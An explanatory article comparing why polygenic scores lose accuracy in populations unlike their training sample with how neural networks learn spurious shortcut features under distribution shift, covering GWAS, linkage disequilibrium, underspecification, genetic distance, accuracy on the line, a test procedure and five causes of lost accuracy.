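# What polygenic score portability failures teach about spurious features under distribution shift

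## Polygenic scores, spurious features and distribution shift

A polygenic score is a number, computed from a person's DNA, that predicts a trait such as height, blood pressure or the risk of heart disease. To build one, researchers record the DNA and the trait in a large group of people and estimate how strongly each of many genetic differences is associated with the trait. They then score a new person by adding up the estimates for the genetic differences that person has. Scores often predict worse in people whose ancestry or circumstances differ from those of the original group. Geneticists call this poor portability. Portability is how well a predictor keeps its accuracy in people or data unlike its training sample.

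A similar failure occurs in machine learning. A neural network can perform very well on data that resemble its training set but badly on data that do not, because it learned to rely on a pattern that merely accompanied the right answer during training. The two fields have mostly studied the problem separately, using different terms.

### From DNA to a score

At most positions in the genome, nearly everyone carries the same DNA letter. A position where people differ is called a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, and the versions found there are called alleles. Since people inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, each person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given allele. An allele's frequency is its share of all the chromosomes in a population, so at a frequency of 30%, people carry 0.6 copies on average. Allele frequencies differ between populations. *Reading tea leaves* (Coop,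 2019) explains that separated populations can diverge even without natural selection, because chance affects which alleles parents pass on.

UK Biobank, a British research collection with data on about 500,000 volunteers, covers roughly 93 million variants (Collister, Liu and Clifton, 2022, *Calculating Polygenic Risk Scores (PRS) in UK Biobank*). Laboratories read a much smaller set of positions directly and inferred the rest, which works because parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. The resulting correlation between nearby variants is called linkage disequilibrium, and its strength depends on a population's history. Navoly, in *Ancestral diversity in complex disease genetics*, describes how the groups that left Africa fell sharply in size, after which their descendants had longer blocks of correlated variants than African populations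 have.

Linkage disequilibrium helps researchers fill in missing genetic data, but it also makes causes harder to identify. Coop imagines a study of tea drinking in Britain in which two neighbouring SNPs are both associated with drinking a lot of tea. Only one affects the habit, but the mutation at the other arose at a similar time on the same genetic background, so the same people tend to carry both. A researcher with only British data could easily pick the wrong SNP. That mistake might matter little in France, which shares much of Britain's genetic history, but in a more distant population the two SNPs may no longer be correlated. The SNP that affects tea drinking is a causal feature, an input that influences the outcome. Its neighbour is a tag feature, an input that predicts the outcome only because it correlates with a causal feature.

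The weights in a score usually come from a genome-wide association study, or GWAS, which is a regression of the trait on each of many variants in turn. Uffelmann, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Genome-wide association studies*, write the regression for one SNP as

y = Wα + xβ + g + e

Here y is the trait, x is the number of copies each person carries, and β, the quantity of interest, is the average change in the trait that goes with one more copy. W holds covariates such as age, sex and measures of ancestry, with effects α. The term g is the combined effect of all the other SNPs, and e is whatever remains. Because a GWAS involves so many tests, geneticists usually claim an association only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by the number of independent common variants, about one million.

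A score is then a weighted sum. For a person j and a set of m variants,

score(j) = β₁x₁ⱼ + β₂x₂ⱼ + … + βₘxₘⱼ

where xᵢⱼ is the number of copies of variant i that person j carries. Take three variants with invented weights for height: +0.3 cm, −0.2 cm and +0.5 cm per copy. Someone who carries 2, 1 and 0 copies has a score of (2 × 0.3) + (1 × −0.2) + (0 × 0.5) = 0.4 cm. Someone with 0, 1 and 2 copies has (0 × 0.3) + (1 × −0.2) + (2 × 0.5) = 0.8 cm. The prediction is that the second person will be 0.4 cm taller, other things being equal. Real scores have the same form and many more terms, from a few hundred to millions.

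The same example shows how a tag can mislead. Suppose the third variant has no effect itself but, in the training population, always sits on the same chromosome as a neighbouring variant that adds 0.5 cm. The regression gives the tag a weight of 0.5 cm, and the score predicts well in that population. Now suppose that in another population both variants have the same effects, but only half of the chromosomes with the tag carry the neighbour, and no chromosomes without the tag do. Each copy of the tag now goes with 0.25 cm on average, but the score still adds 0.5 cm because its weight reflects the correlation in the training population.

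Because a GWAS tests variants one at a time, several neighbours can all pick up the same causal signal, and adding their effects would count that signal more than once. To avoid this, score builders either keep a thinned-out subset of variants or use statistical models that share the signal among correlated ones. *Principles and methods for transferring polygenic risk scores across global populations* (Kachuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) notes that many of the remaining variants are still tags. A score also leaves out rare variants, most interactions between genes, and the environment, which in genetics means all non-genetic influences on a trait. *Polygenic risk scores in human genetics for study design discovery and translation* (Qu and Hakonarson, 2026) therefore treats a score as a "model-dependent, population-specific estimate" of one part of inherited risk.

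### Measuring accuracy

For a trait on a continuous scale, such as height, the usual measure of accuracy is R², the share of the variation in the trait that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

R² is 0 for a model that guesses the average for everyone and 1 for a model that predicts perfectly. Age, sex and ancestry also predict many traits, so geneticists commonly fit one model with those covariates alone and a second that adds the polygenic score. They credit the score with the gain in R² between the two. Uffelmann and colleagues identify the upper limit of that gain as the SNP-based heritability, the share of variation in the trait that all the SNPs together could explain.

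Heritability depends on the population as well as the trait. If diets vary more in one country than in another, genes account for a smaller share of the differences in weight in the first country, and even a perfect genetic predictor would have a lower R² there. Comparisons between populations often use relative accuracy, which is R² in the new population divided by R² in the training population. A score with an R² of 0.20 in the training population and 0.10 in the new one has a relative accuracy of 50%.

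### Ancestry, and whose DNA the scores come from

Genetic ancestry varies continuously, though phrases like "people of European ancestry" suggest separate groups. Geneticists usually describe ancestry using principal components, the directions along which a dataset varies most. In genetic data the first few often follow ancestry, so people with similar family origins land close together on a plot of them. Researchers divide this continuum into groups using cut-offs that Kachuri and colleagues call arbitrary. In their example from a Los Angeles biobank, an algorithm labelled each patient according to the nearest reference populations. It put 61% in the European group and 17% in the admixed American group, and could not classify 6%. These groups are also distinct from race and ethnicity, which are social categories that line up only loosely with genetic ancestry.

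Most scores are based on data from one part of that continuum. Kachuri and colleagues report that more than 85% of GWAS have been conducted in people of European ancestries. The share of participants is even higher, at 89.31% in March 2020 and 95.67% at a later, unstated date, according to a University of Oxford notice, *GWAS Diversity Monitor partners Link23*. *Monitoring diversity in genome-wide association studies* (2026) reports that 84% of participants were recruited in high-income countries, which have about 17% of the world's population. The participant figures need some care, because the same people can appear in many studies. UK Biobank volunteers, for example, have contributed to thousands of publications, and adding up study sizes counts them again each time.

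The imbalance has several causes. Assembling a large enough sample costs more than most laboratories can afford, so most GWAS reuse existing collections, which have historically concentrated on Europeans. Geneticists also worried about confounding, in which a third factor linked to both the input and the outcome produces an association between them. They were particularly concerned about population stratification, where ancestry is linked both to variant frequencies and to other influences on the trait. Coop recounts how this worry led them to work mainly within groups they considered genetically homogeneous. *Advancing equity in human genomics through tissue-specific multi-ancestry molecular data* adds that scientists have engaged too little with other communities, and that past harm has left some of those communities distrustful of medical research. Manufacturers reinforced the imbalance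 by designing many early genotyping arrays around variants common in Europeans.

As a result, using a polygenic score outside the training group almost always involves a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Allele frequencies, linkage disequilibrium and environments can all differ at once. Navoly reports accuracy up to 4.9 times lower in non-European populations.

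### Neural networks and the features they learn

A neural network also uses adjustable weights to turn an input into a prediction, but it does so in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first list is the brightness of the pixels. The numbers computed between the input and the prediction are called activations.

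Training sets the weights. The standard procedure is empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the weights θ that make the average error on the training examples as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) × [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

Each x is an input, each y is its correct label, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In practice, a computer takes a small batch of examples, works out which slight change to each weight would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats this many thousands of times. The formula contains nothing about causes, so any pattern that lowers the average loss is useful, regardless of why it correlates with the label. The same is true of the regression in a GWAS.

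A feature, broadly, is any property of the input that a model can use. In a polygenic score, the features are genetic variants, which geneticists list in advance. In a neural network, training creates most of the features as patterns in the activations, and researchers have to find them afterwards. A typical example is a weighted combination of activations that is large when a picture contains water and small when it does not. Many classifiers end with a weighted sum of the final layer's activations, which is the same arithmetic as a polygenic score.

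Some of these features are spurious. A spurious feature, or shortcut, is an input pattern that predicts the label in training through a relationship that may not hold in other data. The tag SNP in the height example is one, and so is a variant that predicts a trait only through confounding.

The classic demonstration with images uses a dataset called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task was to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, they placed 95% of the waterbirds against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A program that looked only at the background would therefore be right 95% of the time, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every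 landbird on water. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land.

Sagawa and colleagues then took a standard image network, already trained on other pictures, and trained it further on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on new images, weighted to match the mix in the training set, was 97.3%. In the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but still did poorly on new birds in unusual places. A network can therefore have high average accuracy and fit its training data perfectly while relying heavily on the background.

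Later methods have done much better on Waterbirds. A comparison in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) includes several with worst-group accuracies of about 87% to 91%, all of which make some use of group labels. Waterbirds is still used as a controlled test, and models trained without such methods can still learn the shortcut. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), training on a random selection of the images gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%.

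### Correspondences between the two fields

The weighted sum suggests pairing variants with input features and GWAS weights with learned weights. The nearest counterpart to an ancestry group is a data source, meaning a set of examples collected in one place or one way, such as the scans from a single hospital. Machine-learning papers often call these sources "environments", but here that word has its genetic meaning.

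A parent passes on one of two copies of each variant, and chance decides which. Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial (2021) point out in *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics* that a study which accounts for the parents' DNA therefore avoids confounding by ancestry altogether. Full siblings have the same parents, so the genetic differences between them are due to chance, which makes siblings useful for estimating direct genetic effects, the causal effects of a person's own variants on that person's trait.

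More generally, a matched pair is two cases that are alike in the suspected confounders. For the bird classifier, it could be a gull and a sparrow in front of the same lake, so the background doesn't help tell them apart. If a model relied on the confounder, its accuracy should drop on such pairs. Within-pair attenuation is the share of above-chance accuracy lost when a model must distinguish the members of matched pairs instead of unrelated pairs. A model that picks the right member in 90% of unrelated pairs and 70% of matched pairs drops from 40 points above chance to 20, an attenuation of 50%.

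The pairings in the table are provisional, and each needs to be tested separately. The first, between SNPs and learned features, is imperfect because a SNP exists before anyone fits a model, while a learned feature comes from fitting one.

| Genetics | Neural networks | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Input feature | A property of the case that enters the prediction |
| GWAS weight | Learned weight | Reflects associations in the training data, causal or not |
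| Ancestry group | Data source | Correlations may change from one to the next |
| Sibling pair | Matched pair | Two cases alike in suspected confounders |

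## Testing a predictor outside its training population

Researchers usually check a predictor by setting aside a random part of their data before training and measuring accuracy on it afterwards. This held-out accuracy shows whether the model has merely memorised its training cases. It reveals little about which features the model uses, because the held-out cases come from the same population and contain the same correlations. A tag SNP or a watery background that helps prediction in the training sample also helps in the held-out sample.

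### A thousand scores for eye pressure

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows how much held-out accuracy can fail to reveal about a polygenic score. D'Amour and colleagues predicted the fluid pressure inside the eye, a risk factor for glaucoma. A GWAS in UK Biobank gave them 4,054 associated variants, which they sorted into 129 clusters of strongly correlated neighbours. They built the standard score from the best representative of each cluster, then built 999 others, each from one randomly chosen variant per cluster. They fitted the weights for all 1,000 scores on the same 82,309 British people, with age, sex and body mass index as additional predictors.

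People counted as British if they lay close to the typical self-described British participant on the first ten principal components. A further 9,662 British people formed the ordinary held-out test set. The remaining 14,898 people formed a "non-British" test group.

In the British test group, the 1,000 scores performed almost equally well, with the standard one slightly ahead. In the non-British group, the errors were larger and varied far more from score to score, and the standard score did no better than the random ones. The scores still generally improved on a model that used only age, sex and body mass index, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on which variants were drawn. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135 (1 would mean the same ordering in both, and 0 no relationship), so the British results were almost no help in choosing the best score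 for the non-British group.

That correlation was low partly because the scores barely differed in the British data, so their ranking there was partly noise. This supports the main point that data from one population couldn't separate good scores from bad ones. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance.

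Underspecification differs from the case in which the most accurate model has to use a shortcut. Doctors sometimes mark the skin in ink around a lesion they suspect is cancerous, and their judgement may rest on information that the photograph lacks. A classifier trained on such photographs needs the ink to reach the highest possible held-out accuracy. High accuracy did not require such a shortcut in the eye-pressure scores. Some of them transferred acceptably, but the standard test could not identify which ones.

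### The same experiment on neural networks

A neural network has no ready-made clusters of interchangeable variants, so D'Amour and colleagues instead varied the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out images, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The spread depended on the type of damage, and was only 0.3 points when they changed the brightness. A larger network with much more training data was more accurate throughout, but its copies also varied, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

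For text, the team trained five copies of the language model BERT from scratch and adapted each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The correlation between a model's associations of gender with profession and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and it had almost no relationship with accuracy. The models therefore didn't need a strong gender shortcut to be accurate, and chance played a large part in how strongly each one used it.

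The medical experiments gave similar results with fewer models. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Another experiment used 15 networks that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. Their performance fell when the team shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests irrelevant to the diagnosis. These alterations also changed the decisions of two copies that differed only in their seed, mostly at different points in patients' records.

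The team also retrained the kidney model without the time of day. It performed as well as before, but a small extra output layer could still recover the time of day from the network with 85% accuracy. Other entries in the records carried the same information, much as neighbouring variants carry information about a SNP that a score leaves out. Deleting a suspect input doesn't guarantee that a model stops using the information it carried.

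### How accuracy changes with genetic distance

The simplest way to measure portability is to compare accuracy between ancestry groups. Saunders, Vrieze and Liu (2026), in *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, took scores for smoking and drinking from GWAS of people with European ancestries and applied them to 217,812 people in All of Us, an American research programme. Relative accuracy averaged 36.0% in people with American ancestries (a genetic category, not a nationality), 22.5% in those with East Asian ancestries and 3.8% in those with African ancestries. The East Asian figure covers only two of the five traits because the sample was too small for the others.

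Such comparisons rest on arbitrary cut-offs and assign everyone within a group the same accuracy. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, replaced the groups with a distance. For person i,

dᵢ = √[(xᵢ · v₁)² + (xᵢ · v₂)² + … + (xᵢ · v₂₀)²]

Here xᵢ is the person's list of genotypes, centred and scaled using the training population, and v₁ to v₂₀ are the first 20 principal components of the training data. Each product is the person's position along one component, so dᵢ is the person's distance from the centre of the training sample.

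They also needed a measure of accuracy for one person. R² won't do, because it compares predictions with outcomes across many people. Ding and colleagues instead used a statistical model of the genetic part of a trait, gᵢ, which is the sum of a person's variants weighted by their true effects. Nobody knows those effects, but training data narrow the range of plausible values. Individual accuracy is then

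rᵢ² = 1 − (average variance of gᵢ after training) / (variance of gᵢ before training)

A value of 1 means that the training data completely determine the genetic part of the person's trait, and 0 means that they add no information about it.

Ding and colleagues trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 white British participants in UK Biobank and applied them to 36,778 patients in a Los Angeles biobank. The correlation between a patient's genetic distance from the training data and the score's accuracy for that patient averaged −0.95 across traits. Accuracy declined with distance within ancestry groups as well as between them. Among patients with European ancestries, it was 14% lower in the furthest tenth than in the nearest tenth. For height, average accuracy was 0.71 in both the furthest tenth of European patients and the nearest tenth of Hispanic Latino patients. The method also estimated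 accuracy for patients whom the ancestry algorithm could not classify.

The correlation of −0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation assumes that variants have the same effects in everyone. The simplest form of the formula for rᵢ² also includes the person's distance from the training data, so a strong correlation follows almost directly from the math. Ding and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound and give an example where it is too high. A variant with a large effect on neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, is common in people with African ancestries but so rare in the training sample that the score omits it. The measure therefore overstates accuracy for African American patients.

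Their check against measured height gives better evidence for a decline. They divided the Los Angeles patients into bins by distance and calculated how well the score predicted height in each one. Accuracy again fell with distance, and the correlation between the two across the bins was −0.92.

### Group accuracy and individual error

If distance tracks accuracy so closely, a doctor might be able to use it to tell a patient how far to trust a score. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on people's actual traits in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*. They ran GWAS for 15 traits in 336,923 UK Biobank participants and made predictions for 69,500 others. On their scale of genetic distance, the average person in the GWAS sample is at 1, Han Chinese people from Beijing are at about 102 and Yoruba people from Ibadan in Nigeria are at about 193.

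To measure group accuracy, they sorted people by distance into 250 bins of 278 people and calculated R² in each. To measure individual accuracy, they squared the difference between the prediction and the trait, after adjusting for factors such as age and sex. Group accuracy for height declined steadily with distance, as in earlier work. But distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in individual squared errors for height, even when they fitted a flexible curve.

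An invented example shows that these results are compatible. Suppose a trait has a variance of 1 everywhere, and a score has an R² of 0.20 in people near the training sample and 0.02 in a group far from it. Its relative accuracy in the far group is then only 10%. If the predictions are correctly scaled in each group, the average squared error is 0.80 in the near group and 0.98 in the far group.

Individual squared errors vary widely around those averages. When errors follow a bell curve with variance s, their squares have a variance of 2s², which is 1.28 in the near group and 1.92 in the far group, or 1.60 on average. Each group's mean is 0.09 from the overall mean, so the difference between groups adds 0.09² = 0.0081, bringing the total variance to about 1.61. Group membership therefore explains 0.0081 / 1.61, or about 0.5%, of the variation in squared error.

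So a score can lose nine-tenths of its R² while distance explains almost none of the differences in error between individuals. Most of a person's error comes from influences on the trait that the score doesn't capture even in the training population. Ding and colleagues' measure leaves out much of this error because it covers only the genetic part of the trait. Distance can help predict how useful a score will be across a population, but it poorly predicts the size of one person's error.

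Wang and colleagues also compared genetic distance with the Townsend index, a measure of social deprivation. Deprivation explained between 0.02% and 0.53% of the variation in individual error, depending on the trait, and for most traits it explained more than distance did. Average error rose with deprivation for 11 of the 15 traits. As explained above, percentages this small can accompany sizeable differences between groups, so they don't justify ignoring deprivation.

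The shape of the decline also differed between traits. Individual-level accuracy for weight and body fat was highest at intermediate distances from the training sample. Group-level accuracy for white blood cell count fell almost to zero a short distance from it. When Wang and colleagues used the nearer part of their test sample to re-estimate the effects of the variants in the lymphocyte score, 31.7% of the effects changed sign, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a type of blood fat. A decay curve for height therefore may not hold for other traits.

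The direction of a trend can depend on the measure. For type 2 diabetes, Wang and colleagues predicted disease in anyone whose score exceeded the 75th percentile of the GWAS sample. Precision, the share of predicted cases who had diabetes, stayed roughly constant at medium and large genetic distances, while recall, the share of people with diabetes whom the score identified, generally rose at large distances. For asthma, the two measures followed similar trends.

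A fixed cut-off could explain the diabetes result, though Wang and colleagues did not establish the cause. Ding and colleagues found that scores drifted with distance for 82 of their 84 traits, and for 30 traits the drift ran in the opposite direction to the trait. If scores drift upwards, more people cross the cut-off, so recall can rise even if the score is no better at distinguishing people with the disease from people without it. Precision could stay constant if the disease were also more common among people far from the training sample.

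### Differences within one ancestry group

A polygenic score's accuracy can vary substantially even among people of very similar ancestry. Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020), in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, studied 337,536 unrelated white British people in UK Biobank. They repeatedly drew separate samples for the GWAS and for testing, and adjusted for 20 principal components.

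A score for diastolic blood pressure was 1.15 times as accurate in women as in men when the GWAS included equal numbers of each. The ratio rose to 1.35 when the GWAS included only women. When it included only men, accuracy was similar in both sexes and somewhat lower overall. A score for body mass index was 1.4 times as accurate in the youngest quarter of participants as in the oldest. A score for years of schooling was twice as accurate in the group with the lowest socioeconomic status as in the highest. Earlier work had found an average gap of about that size between European and East Asian samples.

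Education affects people's later social position, so sorting adults by deprivation also restricts the range of schooling within each group, which can itself change the R² for schooling. Mostafavi and colleagues chose the three traits because earlier research suggested that such differences in accuracy might exist, so the results can't establish how common they are. The results do show that a test that compares only ancestry groups can miss differences as large as those it was meant to find, and that a drop in accuracy between ancestry groups need not have a genetic cause.

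### Subgroups of a neural network's test data

The usual subgroup measure in machine learning is worst-group accuracy. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as one combination of a label and a spurious attribute, such as waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of (correct predictions in g) / (cases in g)

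The figure of 60.0% for the Waterbirds classifier was its worst-group accuracy.

The definition in *Invariance Pair Guidance* requires someone to name the spurious attribute beforehand and label the test cases with it, so a shortcut that nobody suspects won't appear in the breakdown. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists attributes that have caused trouble before, including image texture, backgrounds, infrequent words in text and clinical heuristics in medical data.

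Small groups can also make a model's accuracy appear to differ between populations by chance. If a model is exactly 80% accurate in each of ten groups, and each group has 50 test cases, the lowest of the ten measured accuracies will typically be around 71%. To account for chance variation in a test of ten skin-disease classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels and checked whether accuracy varied more across the classifiers in the real groups than in the shuffled ones. Only one of the four skin types they examined this way showed variation that chance did not easily explain (p = 0.03), and they treat that result as exploratory.

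Testing at several levels of shift can give stronger evidence that a particular shortcut is responsible for a drop in accuracy. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests audio classifiers that learn each category from one or five examples. In the harder versions, a sound more often shares its background with examples from the wrong category. Accuracy was lower on the shifted test than on the ordinary one, and lowest when the overlap was greatest. Unfamiliar recordings could explain a single drop, but a further drop as the background becomes more misleading suggests that the classifiers rely on the background.

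### Distance in activation space

A network has a possible counterpart to genetic distance. Researchers can record the final layer's activations for every training example, find their centre, and measure how far a new input lies from it. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, gives less weight to directions in which the training examples already vary a lot:

d(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)]

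where h(x) is the list of activations for input x, μ is their average over the training data and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The squared form of this distance, calculated from genotypes, appears in Ding and colleagues' formula for individual accuracy.

The analogy has a serious weakness, because a laboratory measures a person's genotype without using the polygenic score, whereas activations come from the model being tested. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on animals such as dogs and foxes, usually pictured on grass, and then shown a cat on grass. If the classifier relies heavily on grass, its activations for the cat may lie close to those for a dog, and the distance would then be small in the cases where the shortcut does the most harm.

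As with ancestry groups, the apparent shape of the decline depends on how researchers divide the data. *OODBench* (2026) tests models that combine images and text, and selects unfamiliar images by scoring how well each one matches its category. Performance on moderately and severely unfamiliar images differed by 7.44 points with a cut-off of 0.05, but by only 1.73 points with a stricter cut-off of 0.005, partly because the stricter cut-off removed many of the hardest images.

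Other methods try to estimate accuracy on new data without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when the test groups involve a strong spurious correlation, but not when the groups are object categories without such a correlation. Because these methods work worst under spurious correlation, the main problem here, labelled cases from the new population are still necessary.

### Accuracy on the line

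Collecting those labels would matter less if accuracy on familiar data reliably predicted accuracy elsewhere. Benchmark studies have often found that it does. When researchers test many models on both kinds of data, the models that do better on one usually do better on the other. After a rescaling that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the results lie close to a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line:

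Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, rescales the accuracies, and a is a constant. If a is positive, the two accuracies rise together. Many researchers took this pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare, because relying more on a shortcut should raise a model's accuracy on familiar data and lower it where the shortcut fails.

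Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averaging can conceal such losses. In one experiment they trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the models' accuracy on the four familiar collections had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on the new one. The researchers then searched for a subset of the test images where this correlation was negative, and found one of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

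A relationship can be negative on most of the images and positive across all of them if accuracy changes much more on the minority. For example, if a better model loses 1 point of accuracy on 77% of the images but gains 20 points on the other 23%, its overall accuracy rises by almost 4 points.

A search through enough subsets could find one with the desired correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used some models to choose the images and different models to test the result. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. Some subsets had recognisable contents. In a wildlife dataset, the selected photographs included partly hidden animals and infrared images, while the rest looked more like the training data.

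The size of the effect varied greatly between datasets. At a weaker threshold, a correlation of −0.3, the reversed subset covered about half of a dataset of online comments but only 6% of one of drawings and photographs of objects. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues describe accuracy on the line as "often" an artifact of aggregation, but in the published abstract they write that it "can be" one, which fits this variation better.

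*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* audited leading benchmarks and found that most still show accuracy on the line. It argues that these benchmarks probably don't change the spurious correlation in a way that would hurt a model relying on it. X-rays from a new hospital, for example, are a poor test of whether a model relies on a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) similarly questions whether accuracy on a different dataset can replace direct tests of known shortcuts in question-answering models.

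Unfamiliar data are not necessarily a better basis for choosing a model. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compared ways of choosing networks that must handle new combinations of familiar attributes.

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, selecting models by their accuracy on familiar data left test accuracy 9.26% short of the best available choice, on average. Selecting by accuracy on unfamiliar data did slightly worse, at 9.97%, but that data consisted of a single held-out combination, which can favour models that happen to handle that case. *Neural Coherence* (2025), which studied how to choose training data for a new task, concludes that one cannot know in advance whether accuracy on familiar data will correlate with accuracy on the target task.

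Accuracy on the line is also compatible with the eye-pressure experiment. The line usually appears across models that differ widely in quality, where a much better model tends to be better everywhere. D'Amour and colleagues compared predictors that were almost equally good on familiar data, so small deviations from any overall trend decided how they ranked on unfamiliar data. Developers often face the same situation when they choose between the final versions of a model.

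### A test procedure

The following steps apply to both polygenic scores and neural networks.

1. Choose the measure according to the predictor's purpose, before looking at the results. A cheap and safe follow-up may justify a focus on recall, while a risky treatment calls for precision. Reporting the size of the errors alongside R² prevents a difference in how much the trait varies from passing for a difference in the quality of the predictions.

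2. Keep entire populations or data sources out of training, and leave at least one untouched until the final test. If developers use every source to choose between models, they no longer have an independent test. They should also give competing methods the same data and the same amount of tuning. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) recounts how a standardised comparison of 14 algorithms traced most earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation.

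3. Train several versions that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed or the variant that represents each cluster. Without them, a developer may credit a method with the good luck of one version, or reject it because of one bad draw.

4. Fit a baseline without the features of interest. For a polygenic score, this is the covariates-only model that geneticists already use. For an image classifier, it can help to train a second model on the backgrounds with the objects removed. The first comparison avoids crediting genes with what age predicts, and the second shows how far the suspected shortcut could carry a model by itself.

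5. Break the results down by distance from the training data and by characteristics such as age, sex, deprivation, hospital or camera. Give the number of cases and the margin of error for each group. This catches failures that an average conceals, and it keeps a small group's bad luck from looking like a failure of the model.

6. Include cases where the suspected shortcut leads to the wrong answer, preferably at several strengths. A new dataset in which the shortcut still works would give false reassurance. For confounding in polygenic scores, comparisons between siblings do a related job.

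## Separating the causes of lost accuracy

A loss of accuracy on new data does not prove that a model learned something spurious. A polygenic score built entirely from causal variants can do worse in a new population, and a neural network that uses only the relevant part of an image can do worse on new images. The reason for the loss matters because different causes need different remedies. If clinics in the new population measure the outcome badly, for example, identifying the causal variants will not fix the measurements.

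### Five causes

A tag feature becomes less useful when its correlation with the causal feature weakens, as in the earlier height example. Backgrounds likewise become less useful to the Waterbirds classifier if many more waterbirds appear on land than in training.

A causal feature may also vary less in the new population. If everyone carries the same allele, it can't account for any differences between people, however strong its effect. For an allele with frequency p, the variance in the number of copies people carry is normally 2p(1 − p). This is 0.50 at a frequency of 50% and 0.18 at 10%, so an allele with the same effect per copy accounts for 36% as much variation at the lower frequency. Wang and colleagues found that a decline in this variance at the score's SNPs appears to be a major reason why accuracy for height falls with genetic distance. A network that estimates people's ages from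 photographs would have the same problem in a class of ten-year-olds. Its typical error in years might not change, but its R² would fall sharply because the pupils barely differ in age.

Sometimes a variant's effect differs between populations. A variant might raise blood pressure more in people who eat a lot of salt, so its average effect would depend on the population's diet. Real differences in effects may partly explain the changes of sign in the lymphocyte score. The equivalent for a network is an input that needs a different label in the new data. For example, "sick" in a headphone review could be praise from one reviewer and a complaint from another.

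The outcome can also become noisier. Suppose genes and environment each contribute a variance of 1 to a trait in the training population, so that a perfect genetic score has an R² of 1/2. If the environmental variance doubles in the new population, the R² of the same score falls to 1/3, a relative accuracy of 67%. Labelling errors in test data can similarly lower a neural network's measured accuracy, because some correct answers are counted as wrong.

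The last cause is confounding. An allele may happen to be more common in the part of a country where people eat a richer diet. It will then predict weight in that country, but not in one where the allele and the diet are unrelated. Similarly, an X-ray classifier could learn to recognise the portable scanner that a hospital uses for its sickest patients. A tag has a causal variant nearby that researchers could in principle find and use instead, but a confounded allele may not.

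Only confounding and changing tags involve a spurious feature. Reduced variation, different effects and noise can lower the accuracy even of a model that uses only causal features.

### How much a changing tag can cost

Suppose a causal variant accounts for the same share of the variation in a trait, v, in both populations. A tag that has a correlation of r with this variant accounts for r² × v. If the correlation is 0.9 in the training population and 0.6 in the new one, then

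relative accuracy = (0.6² × v) / (0.9² × v) = (0.6 / 0.9)² = 0.44

The tag has lost more than half of its accuracy, although the causal variant is just as common and has the same effect as before.

This calculation uses the squared correlation between score and trait, which is the accuracy geneticists get when they refit the score's scale in the new population. A clinic that kept the original weight would predict less accurately, because that weight suits a correlation of 0.9 and now makes the predictions too spread out. Measured by squared prediction error, R² falls from 0.81v to 0.27v, a relative accuracy of 33%.

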